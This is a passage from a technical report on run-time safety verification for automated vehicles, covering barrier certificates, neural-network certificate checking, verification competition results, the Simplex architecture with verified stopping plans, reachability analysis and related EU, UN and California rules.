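| Certified | No query has a solution | The action is safe in the model while the car stays in the working region |
| True violation | A state that breaks a condition | B is not a certificate |
| Spurious violation | A state that breaks only a weakened condition | B may still be a certificate |
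| Timeout | No answer for at least one query | B may still be a certificate |

Only certification settles whether the action is safe. Even a true violation does not prove that the action is dangerous, as the slope of 0.1 illustrates, but the car should still reject it after any result other than certification, including a solver crash or a timeout on one query when the other two have passed.

Distinguishing true violations from spurious ones helps engineers find out why a certificate failed. For the initial and obstacle queries, they can check whether a violation is true by evaluating B at the reported state in exact arithmetic.

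The boundary query is harder because a rounded state almost never lies exactly on B = 0. Engineers can instead look for two nearby states where B has opposite signs. B is continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere on the line segment between them. If the Lie derivative is positive along the whole segment, that point is a real violation. For the slope of 0.1, changing y from 1.49 to 1.51 at x = 11.4 and θ = 0.05 takes B from −0.03 to 0.03. The Lie derivative stays above 0.49 between these two states, so the segment contains a real violation.

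### When the certificate is itself a network

A quadratic is quick to check but can describe only simple shapes. A neural network can follow an irregular boundary more closely, but its formula is much longer. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,417 weights and offsets, compared with six coefficients for a quadratic in two variables.

To check such networks, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the exact formula with simple bounds. They study control barrier functions, which guarantee that at every state some allowed control can keep the system safe. Their method also covers systems without a control input. It has five steps:

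1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each simplex, compute linear upper and lower bounds on B. The method replaces each activation function with two straight lines that enclose it. For inputs z from 0 to 1, for example, tanh z lies between 0.761z and 0.787z + 0.069. Combining these lines layer by layer gives bounds on the output.
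3. Compute similar bounds on the gradient of B and on the dynamics.
4. Combine them into a linear bound on the barrier condition. A linear function on a simplex takes its extreme values at the corners, so the software only has to test those.
5. If the bounds neither prove the condition nor reveal a violation, split the simplex along its longest edge and try again.

The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, and the product of two linear bounds is not linear. Vertovec and colleagues handle this with a *McCormick relaxation*. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. The right-hand side is linear in p and q.

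The tests used tanh networks and systems with two to four state variables. On two benchmarks, bound propagation checked the networks in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two others, which bound propagation checked in 25 and 145 seconds. The slower of these had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The hardest benchmark required about three million simplices and took 2,147 seconds. These times come from a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Newer hardware could be faster, but even the shortest time here would use most of the car's two-second step.

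### Certificates with kinks

Networks with ReLU activations need a different treatment because they are piecewise linear. They divide the state space into regions with flat sides, and within each region B is linear, with a constant gradient. B can have a kink where two regions meet, and its gradient and Lie derivative are undefined there. Some earlier methods assign the ReLU a slope at its kink, which Ren and colleagues criticise as lacking mathematical rigour.

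They prove an exact condition instead. A region counts as *valid* if the boundary B = 0 crosses its interior or runs along one of its faces. Under mild assumptions about the boundary, trajectories cannot leave the set {B ≤ 0} if and only if, in every valid region, the gradient multiplied by f is at most zero at each boundary state, including those on the region's edges. (Ren and colleagues use the opposite sign for B.)

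One example is B = max(x, y) − 1 for the first linear system, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2y. A ReLU network can compute this function as x + max(0, y − x) − 1. The boundary has a corner at (1, 1), where the gradient is undefined. Where x is larger, the gradient is (1, 0), and its product with the dynamics is −x, which is −1 on the boundary. Where y is larger, the product is −2y, which is −2 on the boundary. Both products are negative right up to the corner, so no trajectory leaves the set. This boundary fits the corner of the initial box exactly, which no ellipse can do.

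The condition allows a product of zero, although the weak inequality was unsound in the earlier example of B = x³ because the gradient was zero at the boundary. Ren and colleagues' assumptions rule out a zero gradient in a valid region, so the gradient's product with f gives the true direction of motion across the boundary.

To apply the condition, the software first finds two states where B has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a valid region. It then moves to neighbouring regions through the faces that the boundary crosses, until it finds no new ones. This search covers the whole boundary only if the boundary is connected. For a linear system, the software can check each region by linear programming. For a nonlinear system, it first searches for a violation by numerical optimisation. If it finds none, it uses dReal to try to prove that none exists.

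An earlier exact method also had to check every combination of regions that meet at a point. If ten regions meet, there are 1,023 combinations, while the new condition needs at most ten checks. In 24 tests, the new method proved 17 certificates valid and showed the other seven were invalid. The earlier method proved five valid and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the rest. The table lists the new method's range of running times and the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

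| System | Variables | Fastest check | Slowest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 3.9 s (32) | 774 s (96, 96) |
| Complex | 3 | 5.3 s (32) | 19,686 s (96, 96) |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7.8 s (8, 8) | 22,571 s (24, 24) |
| Decay | 6 | 348 s (8, 8) | 31,113 s (12, 12) |

The slowest check took more than eight and a half hours for a network with only 24 hidden neurons, so methods like these are better suited to certificates that engineers prepare offline. For the car, a quadratic template keeps the run-time check small.

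### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). A safety certificate has to meet its conditions throughout the state space, whereas most benchmarks in the competition test a network only near particular inputs, such as slightly altered versions of one image.

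The benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, each with two certificates, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The designers merge the certificate, the controller and the dynamics into one network that a general-purpose verifier can check. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 12 instances, six with valid certificates and six with violations.

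| Tool | Proved valid | Violations found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Nine of the twelve tools found every violation, but only three proved every valid certificate. Run-time checking requires these proofs because the car can act only after its certificate is proved valid. The best-performing tools in the competition combine linear bounds with repeated splitting and run on graphics cards, as Vertovec and colleagues' method does.

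The results do not show whether these tools are fast enough for use in a moving car. The competition gave no extra credit for finishing before the time limit, and it corrected for start-up time, which was 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck and 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. A vehicle would have to keep the verifier loaded between checks to avoid this delay.

### What still has to be right

A passed check is only as reliable as the solver. On the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT, which solved all of the cersyve benchmark, gave 94 such answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose code was written by AI, gave none. These totals do not separate false proofs from false violations, which matters because a false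 proof could lead to a collision, while a false violation only makes the car use its fallback unnecessarily.

Rounding is another source of error. A theorem about real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds each result, unless the program accounts for the rounding. The competition used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so it could count both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem as correct. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a counterexample's output was off by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

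The solver also cannot detect mistakes in the code that builds the sets and writes the queries. If this code leaves out an obstacle, the obstacle query becomes easier to pass. If it gives the heading in degrees where the formula expects radians, the proof applies to a model that doesn't match the car. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes with test problems whose answers they know. In the example above, the checker should accept y² − 1.31 − 0.3x and reject y² − 1.11 − 0.1x. It should also reject the constant function −1 whenever there is an obstacle in the working region.

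Finally, the model has to describe the real system. In cersyve's robot dog task, the dynamics model is a neural network fitted to data, so a proof applies to that network and not directly to the robot.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Engineers can take less on trust by writing part of the safety argument in an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a language called Vehicle to connect such proofs with neural network verifiers. The verifier proves that a network has a property, and the theorem prover checks a proof that any controller with this property keeps the system safe.

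The main example is a neural network steering a car in a crosswind. At each time step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀. The verifier has to prove that, when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output differs from s₀ − 2s₁ by less than 1.25.

Substituting this into the equations of motion shows why the property is enough. The car's next position equals the change in the wind, minus twice the latest sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the network's deviation from s₀ − 2s₁. The absolute value of this total is always less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next sensor reading therefore stays within 3.25, and the same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues prove safety over unlimited time for this car in four theorem provers,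 and for a medical device with continuous dynamics in one of them, Rocq.

The same approach could help with run-time certificates if engineers used a theorem prover to prove, once, both the working-region theorem and the step from the three queries to safety. The car would then rely on the solver only to answer the queries. Removing that reliance would require the solver to produce a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

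### Setting a time limit

The solver needs a fixed time limit because some queries may take much longer than others. The limit must leave enough time to check the fallback action before the same deadline. A separate timer should enforce the limit in case the solver stops responding.

A longer time limit lets more checks finish, but it can make the problem harder. If the vehicle stretches the initial box to cover its movement during the check, it must allow for the full limit, not just the average check time. At 10 m/s, every extra tenth of a second lengthens the box by a metre. Engineers can choose the limit by measuring how long successful proofs take on realistic problems and finding the point where extra time yields few more certificates.

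Running the three queries in parallel saves time, and the software can stop all of them as soon as one finds a violation. If the initial query fails by a small amount, subtracting a constant from B may repair the certificate. All three queries must then run again, because the change also moves the boundary.

### Learning from failed checks

Abate and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to refine the meta-network's training. The most direct way is to save the problem on which the meta-network failed, have FOSSIL find a valid certificate for it offline, and add the result to the training set. This also works after a timeout, when there is no counterexample to use.

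Another way is to add a penalty to the training loss for each counterexample. If B is positive at a state in the initial set, the penalty can be the value of B there. This value is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so the software can easily compute how each one should change. For the boundary query, the penalty can use the Lie derivative. At the counterexample for the slope of 0.1, the Lie derivative becomes negative once the slope exceeds about 0.15. But the whole boundary needs a slope of about 0.26, so training on that one state is not enough. The software has to check the new function and collect further counterexamples, as in FOSSIL's own loop.

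Spurious violations suggest that the training certificates need larger margins. Failures of the obstacle query suggest that the certificates need to be tighter on every side, because the meta-network does not receive the obstacles as inputs and so cannot adapt to them.

Retraining can raise or lower the number of false alarms, so engineers should test each new network on problems they have kept out of training.

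## Acting on the result and falling back

The result of the check determines what the car does for the next two seconds. In the run-time loop that Abate and colleagues designed, the car carries out the base controller's action if the certificate for that action passes. If the solver finds a violation, the fallback controller chooses a different speed and turn rate. The software then builds a new working region and certificate for that action and checks the certificate the same way. If the second check also fails, the car stops.

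In the flow chart in Potomkin's thesis, a check that runs out of time leads to a stop, without a second attempt. This makes sense if the time limit is as long as the whole step. With a shorter limit, the car could treat a timeout like a violation and try the fallback action. If each check takes up to 0.7 seconds, two fit into a two-second step. The car keeps moving during the checks, so it has to check each action while carrying out the previous one.

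### The Simplex architecture

The loop is a variant of the *Simplex architecture*, an established design for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller handles normal operation, a high-assurance controller keeps the system safe but performs less well, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the high-assurance controller and the decision module. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its high-assurance controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

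The decision module must check more than whether the next state is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that physical systems have inertia, so it may be too late to act once the system reaches that state. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, five metres from a parked van, still won't have hit the van a tenth of a second later, but it needs ten metres to stop.

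The module therefore works with *recoverable* states, from which the high-assurance controller can keep the system safe forever. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to decide when to switch. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one time step, and the module switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. For the braking car from the first section, a state is recoverable if the gap is more than v²/10 metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the module decides every tenth of a second, the gap can shrink by another metre before the next decision, so the car must start braking at 11 metres. If the module decides every two seconds, the car must start braking at 30 metres.

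Finding the recoverable set is easy for a car braking in a straight line. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers can also compute a controller and switching rule directly when the dynamics and constraints are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the practical options into switching formulas worked out in advance, safe sets fixed in advance, and "proofs on demand", which move certification to run time.

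The loop with the meta-network produces proofs on demand. Nobody has proved that its fallback controller keeps the car safe, so it is not a high-assurance controller in the Simplex sense. Its actions must pass the same check as the base controller's. The designers therefore don't have to verify either controller, but when both controllers' actions fail the check, safety depends entirely on the final stop.

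### The simulated drive

Abate and colleagues tested the loop on one simulated drive with the three-state car (x, y and θ). The car starts in the top right corner of a map with stationary, box-shaped obstacles and has to reach a target region. The drive lasts 20 time units, split into ten steps of two units each.

The base controller ignores the obstacles. It slows the car near the target and sets the turn rate to 0.06 times the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the target. The printed formula for that direction uses an ordinary arctangent, which gives the same angle for a target straight ahead and one directly behind, so a working program would need the two-argument version.

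At steps 2 and 7, the base controller's action would have driven the car into an obstacle. The fallback controller used the same controller but gave it the unsafe state as its target and then reversed the turn rate, so that the car turned away. The car avoided both collisions without having to stop.

The steering rule does not turn the car away from an obstacle directly in front of it, because the angle to the unsafe state is zero and so the turn rate is also zero. If the unsafe state lies 30 degrees to the left, the car turns right at about 0.03 radians per time unit, which changes its heading by 3.6 degrees in one step. The speed formula helps a little, because the controller now slows down near the obstacle instead of the target. It chooses a speed of 0.06 at a distance of 0.1, compared with almost 0.2 far away. A fallback controller that proposed several turn rates and checked each one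 would be more dependable.

The printed top speed of 0.2 is below the network's training range, and Abate and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. At that speed, the car would cover at most 4 units of distance in the whole drive. If the units are metres and seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s² from that speed would stop within 4 millimetres, so the drive would provide almost no evidence about stopping. A single drive with two interventions is enough to show that the loop can work, but too little to estimate how often the fallback succeeds.

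### Comparison with running FOSSIL on the road

Abate and colleagues gave 100 certification problems from the car directly to FOSSIL to test whether the meta-network was worth training. A certificate that takes more than two seconds to produce is too late for the step it was meant for.

| | FOSSIL alone | Meta-network and dReal |
|---|---|---|
| Certified within 2 seconds | 78% | 99% |
| Mean time | 7.11 s, excluding timeouts | under 0.7 s |
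| Slowest success | 160.63 s | under 0.7 s |
| Offline preparation | none | 10 hours |

FOSSIL reached the 200-second time limit on three problems, and the meta-network produced valid certificates for all three. FOSSIL solved another 19 problems within the limit but missed the two-second deadline. It took 690 seconds in total to solve 97 problems, and the 78 that met the deadline took at most 156 of those seconds, so the 19 late ones took at least 28 seconds each on average. FOSSIL would have needed a computer about 80 times as fast to solve the slowest of them in time.

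FOSSIL might do better if each search on the road started from the previous certificate, as searches do in the offline stage, but Abate and colleagues report no such test. The gap between 78% and 99% is still too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100.

Abate and colleagues report times that don't fully agree. They write that producing and checking a certificate takes less than 0.7 seconds, but also that a whole iteration of the loop, which includes that work, takes about 0.03 seconds. They don't explain the difference. The first figure could be an upper limit and the second a typical time, or the second could leave out the solver. Until someone measures the time, a designer would have to plan for 0.7 seconds.

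### When the car cannot stop in time

In the model, speed is an input that the controller chooses, so the controller can stop the car instantly by setting v to zero. A real car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs two seconds and ten metres to stop. The loop orders a stop only after both actions have failed their checks, and it does not check that those ten metres are clear.

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 45 metres away, with no way round it. The solver correctly certifies the next two steps as safe, and each takes the car 20 metres forward. The car is now 5 metres from the wall and still doing 10 m/s. Both controllers' next actions fail the check, so the car brakes, but it still hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

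A longer horizon would not prevent this. With steps of four seconds, the solver would certify the first 40 metres in one step and leave the car in the same position.

### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

The remedy is to carry out an action only if a verified stopping manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. Mehmood and colleagues build this rule into a version of Simplex that they call "black-box" because it can be used without knowing how either controller works.

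Their decision module always stores a plan, which is a sequence of commands. The plan has to be *permanently safe*. This means that the system stays safe while it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. For a car, the last command can be to keep the brakes on. Each step has four parts:

1. The base controller proposes an action.
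2. A second controller extends the action into a full plan, such as "drive on for two seconds, then brake to a standstill".
3. The decision module tries to verify the whole plan. If it succeeds, the new plan replaces the stored one. If it fails or runs out of time, the stored plan stays.
4. The car carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the car repeats it.

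The proof that the car stays safe uses induction to show that, at the start of every step, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state.

- **First step.** The car is parked in a safe place with the brakes on, and the stored plan is to keep them on. The claim holds.
- **Every later step.** Suppose the claim holds at the start of some step. After part 3, the stored plan is either the old one, which is safe by assumption, or a new one that the module has just verified. Its first command therefore takes the car to a safe state. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from that state, because it is the remainder of a plan that was safe to the end. So the claim also holds at the start of the next step.

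The car therefore never enters an unsafe state. The proof requires an accurate model, a sound check and a safe starting state, but no assumptions about the two controllers.

A module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, but it would keep the car parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The base controller stays in charge the whole time if its commands always leave a permanently safe plan available, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every such plan.

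The table applies both loops to the car that is driving towards the wall.

| Distance to the wall | Original loop | Loop with a stop in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Needs 20 m: certified | Needs 20 + 10 m: certified |
| 25 m | Needs 20 m: certified | Needs 20 + 10 m: rejected, so the car brakes |
| Outcome | 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, then a collision | Standing still, 15 m from the wall |

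Mehmood and colleagues tested their design on simulated groups of F-16s that neural networks steered across a circle. Two aircraft collided under the networks alone, but when the decision module was added, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. F-16s can't stop in the air, so a safe plan can end with each one flying in its own circle, clear of the others.

A barrier certificate can verify the braking phase of a car's plan. Speed then has to become a fourth state variable, with dv/dt = −5. Suppose that a two-second action ends with the car at x ≤ 21, with a speed of at most 10 m/s, and that there is a wall at x ≥ 31.2. Take

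B = x + 0.1v² + 0.01v − 31.1.

At the start of braking, B is at most 21 + 10 + 0.1 − 31.1 = 0. At the wall, it is at least 0.1. Its Lie derivative is

v cos θ − 5(0.2v + 0.01) = v cos θ − v − 0.05,

which is at most −0.05 for any heading. All three conditions hold, so the car cannot reach the wall before it stops. The term 0.1v² is the braking distance.

The working region for this certificate contains only speeds of zero or more. If the region is large enough in every other direction, the car can leave it only by coming to a standstill. The guarantee therefore lasts throughout braking, after which the car stays where it stopped.

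The existing meta-network cannot propose certificates like this one, because all its training examples have constant speed. Potomkin's software also doesn't handle systems that switch from one rule of motion to another. A plan to drive and then brake would need two certificates, one for each phase. The second would start from a box that contains every state in which the first phase can end.

### The cost of false alarms

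At the 0.5% failure rate from the validity test, a car that checks once every two seconds would need its fallback controller about nine times an hour. The rate on a real road would probably be higher, because the test included no obstacles.

How often the car has to stop depends on how often the fallback action also fails its check. If it also failed 0.5% of the time, independently of the base action, the car would stop about once every 22 hours. But the two checks are unlikely to be independent, because they start from the same box and heading and use the same network. If the fallback failed in one of every ten cases where the base action failed, the car would stop almost once an hour. Abate and colleagues do not report how often the fallback fails in those cases.

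In the loop that keeps a stop in reserve, a single failed check can bring the car to a standstill. If the stored plan has reached its braking phase, the car starts to brake, and two seconds at 5 m/s² are enough to stop it from 10 m/s. With a check every 0.7 seconds, the car would lose only 3.5 m/s before the next attempt, but at the same failure rate per check it would have about 26 failures an hour.

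A longer plan avoids some of this braking. If the module has verified that the car can drive on for four seconds and then brake, the car still has two seconds of verified driving left after one failed check, and it has to brake only if the next check fails too. At 10 m/s, however, the longer plan needs 50 metres of clear road instead of 30.

A false alarm can also leave the car stuck. The meta-network always returns the same coefficients for the same input, so if the base controller of a stationary car keeps proposing the same action, the same certificate will keep failing. The car can try a different speed or turn rate. If it is standing in a safe place, it could also run FOSSIL, because it no longer has a two-second deadline. FOSSIL solved 97 of the 100 problems in the comparison when given up to 200 seconds for each.

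### Chattering and sudden braking

*Chattering* is rapid switching between two modes of control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* recommends Simplex partly because safety filters, which correct a controller's commands as it runs, tend to chatter. Simplex can also chatter, for example when the target lies behind an obstacle. The base controller steers towards the target, the solver rejects the action and the fallback controller steers away. At the next step, the solver accepts the base controller's action, and the car turns back towards the target. Every action is safe, but the car weaves from side to side and makes little progress.

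Engineers can reduce chattering by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the base controller than for taking it away. In the braking example, the car might start braking when the gap is 11 metres but return control only when the gap is 5 metres larger than the speed requires. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the decision module switches back only when the system is both safe and stable. In Mehmood and colleagues' design, the base controller regains control as soon as one of its plans passes. The induction still holds however often the system switches.

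Sudden braking is more dangerous, because the certificate covers only the obstacles in the unsafe set, and a car following behind may not be one of them. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the one in front brakes at 5 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car travels 20 metres before stopping and the front car travels 10, so they collide unless the gap between them was more than 10 metres.

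If the front car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 1.7 metres. But that car then needs 25 metres to stop, so a plan to drive for two seconds and then brake needs 45 metres of clear road. The car could store a gentle braking plan when there is enough clear road ahead and keep hard braking for when there isn't.

### What the rules require

European Union law specifies what a driverless vehicle must do when it cannot continue. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches it through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which it must perform when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as a type of road or weather, or when a failure prevents it from driving.

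During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking the traffic and the road into account. It must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. It must also warn its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. It may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone.

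These requirements go further than the stop in the run-time loop. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s needs 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop, so a two-second action at a constant 10 m/s followed by a stop needs 32.5 metres of clear road. Braking in a straight line may also leave the car in a traffic lane when a safer place is nearby. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's safe plan could steer to the side of the road before stopping. A certificate for that plan would have to cover the steering as well as the braking.

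It is less clear whether a failed safety check counts as a failure under the regulation. The European Commission defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault, but a solver that rejects a bad certificate is working as intended. The regulation also requires vehicles to adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. A car that stopped every hour because of false alarms might break this requirement even if it always stopped in a safe place.

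An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left these definitions unchanged and added rules for automated valet parking. Under one of these rules, if a parking car only appears to have left its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, it doesn't have to enter a minimal risk condition and can continue once it has confirmed its position.

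A United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

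Proposed guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' own term, as a full stop with the parking brake on. Depending on the situation, the vehicle could meet this by stopping in its lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway first, or driving to the nearest parking space. In April 2026 the engineering association SAE noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

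California's rules, adopted in April 2026, would make the consequences of false alarms easier to see. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must tell the state about system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the immobilisation category covers only vehicles operating without a driver. The manual intervention it refers to includes a person on board driving the vehicle or, if the vehicle has no manual controls, support from a remote driver.

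## Other ways to judge safety while driving

Without a barrier certificate, a vehicle's software can decide quickly whether an action is safe in other ways. It can compute an over-approximation of the reach set directly, which also gives a proof, or evaluate a safety function that a neural network learned in advance. Learned functions are fast and can handle more state variables, but most of their answers lack proof.

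### Computing the reach set step by step

*Set propagation* follows a whole set of states forward in time instead of a single trajectory. The software starts from the initial box and divides the horizon into short steps. For each step, it finds a slightly larger box that the car cannot leave during the step, and bounds the dynamics f over that box. These bounds limit how fast each side of the step's starting box can move outwards. Moving each side at its limit for the length of the step gives a new box that contains every possible state at the end of the step, and the next step starts from this box. If no box overlaps an obstacle at any time during any step, the car is safe in the model.

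Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and turns left at 0.1 radians per second. It starts with |y| ≤ 1 and a heading within 0.05 radians of straight ahead. With a single two-second step, the software knows only that the heading stays below 0.25. The sideways speed is then at most 10 sin 0.25, or 2.47 m/s, so y is at most 5.95. The car actually reaches that heading only at the end, and y never exceeds 3.98. Shorter steps reduce the error:

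| Step length | Number of steps | Bound on y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1 | 5.95 m | 1.96 m |
| 1 s | 2 | 4.97 m | 0.98 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 4.48 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.25 s | 8 | 4.23 m | 0.25 m |

Halving the step roughly halves the error and doubles the work. With a wall at y = 4.3, only the last row proves that the car is safe. But every row is a valid over-approximation, so the software can stop after any completed row and still have a sound answer. Algorithms with this property are called *anytime* algorithms.

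Each box also belongs to a known interval of time, so the software can compare it with the positions an obstacle could occupy during that interval. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) does this for a car in a recorded traffic scene. It represents six other vehicles as 170 unsafe sets, each covering a tenth of a second. The same approach can prove safety for a car that follows another at a constant distance, a problem for which no certificate B(x) exists.

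### Racing cars at one-tenth scale

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests an anytime algorithm on small racing cars with a laser scanner, a camera and an onboard computer. The model's four state variables are the car's two position coordinates, heading and speed. Twenty times a second, the software takes the controller's latest command, assumes the command stays fixed for one second, and computes the reach set for that second. The first pass uses ten steps, and each later pass halves the step length. The software stops when it estimates that another pass would exceed the 25-millisecond limit.

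If the reach set overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a fallback controller takes over. The main controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 1.5 seconds. The prediction assumes other cars keep their current speed and direction, so the proof does not cover a car that swerves.

Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulation. A path follower keeps to the centre line of the track and ignores obstacles, a neural network steers from camera images, and a gap follower heads for the widest opening. Each controller drove 60 one-minute races without the fallback and 60 with it, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s.

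| Main controller | Races with a collision, no fallback | Races with a collision, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for all three controllers, but their figures show an increase for the gap follower. With the fallback in use, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed. The fallback is a slower, unverified gap follower limited to 0.3 m/s, while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s. Some of those cars may have hit it from behind, although the paper does not give a cause for the collisions. A longer horizon eliminated all collisions in later tests, but the fallback drove much more of the time.

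The check also rejected many harmless commands. In one set of five races without the fallback, it labelled 36% of the gap follower's commands unsafe, yet the car never collided. One likely reason is that the check treats each command as fixed for a full second, although the controller issues a new one every 50 milliseconds. A high pass rate did not guarantee a safe race either. In one set of races with obstacles, 97% of the path follower's commands passed, but the car collided every time because nothing intervened when the other 3% failed.

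On the car's own computer, a check took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed the 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of cases. The narrow test track lowered this average, because a pass ends as soon as it finds an overlap, and overlaps were common there. In simulation on a laptop, the software missed the limit in just under 3% of cases. Neither computer ran a real-time operating system, which could have enforced the deadlines.

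Uncertainty about the car made the check much more cautious. With an exact model and position, the camera network kept control 80% of the time. Allowing the model's parameters to vary by 20% reduced this to 63%. When the parameters could vary by 45% and the position came from the car's own localisation software, the network kept control only 1.6% of the time.

### Fail-safe trajectories on the road

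In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) applied set propagation to a full-size automated vehicle and tested it in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Their check compares the space the vehicle could occupy with the space other road users could occupy. The plan is safe if the two never overlap under any sensor noise and disturbances within the modelled limits.

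In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff developed this into a safety layer that can check the output of an existing motion planner. For each planned trajectory, the layer needs a *fail-safe trajectory*, a verified way to reach a safe state such as a standstill. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a cycle that works like the loop that keeps a stop in reserve, and the same induction proves the cycle safe. But if a check fails, the planner first adapts its proposal and tries again. The vehicle follows its existing fail-safe trajectory only if no proposal passes.

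The planning horizon has to be long enough for the vehicle to reach a safe state, so gentler braking makes the check more cautious. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and other vehicles can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 1.25 seconds, and each of the others could by then be up to 6.25 metres from where it would be at constant velocity. If it brakes at 4 m/s², stopping takes 2.5 seconds and that distance grows to 25 metres, and at 2 m/s² it grows to 100 metres. The 2018 study used 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

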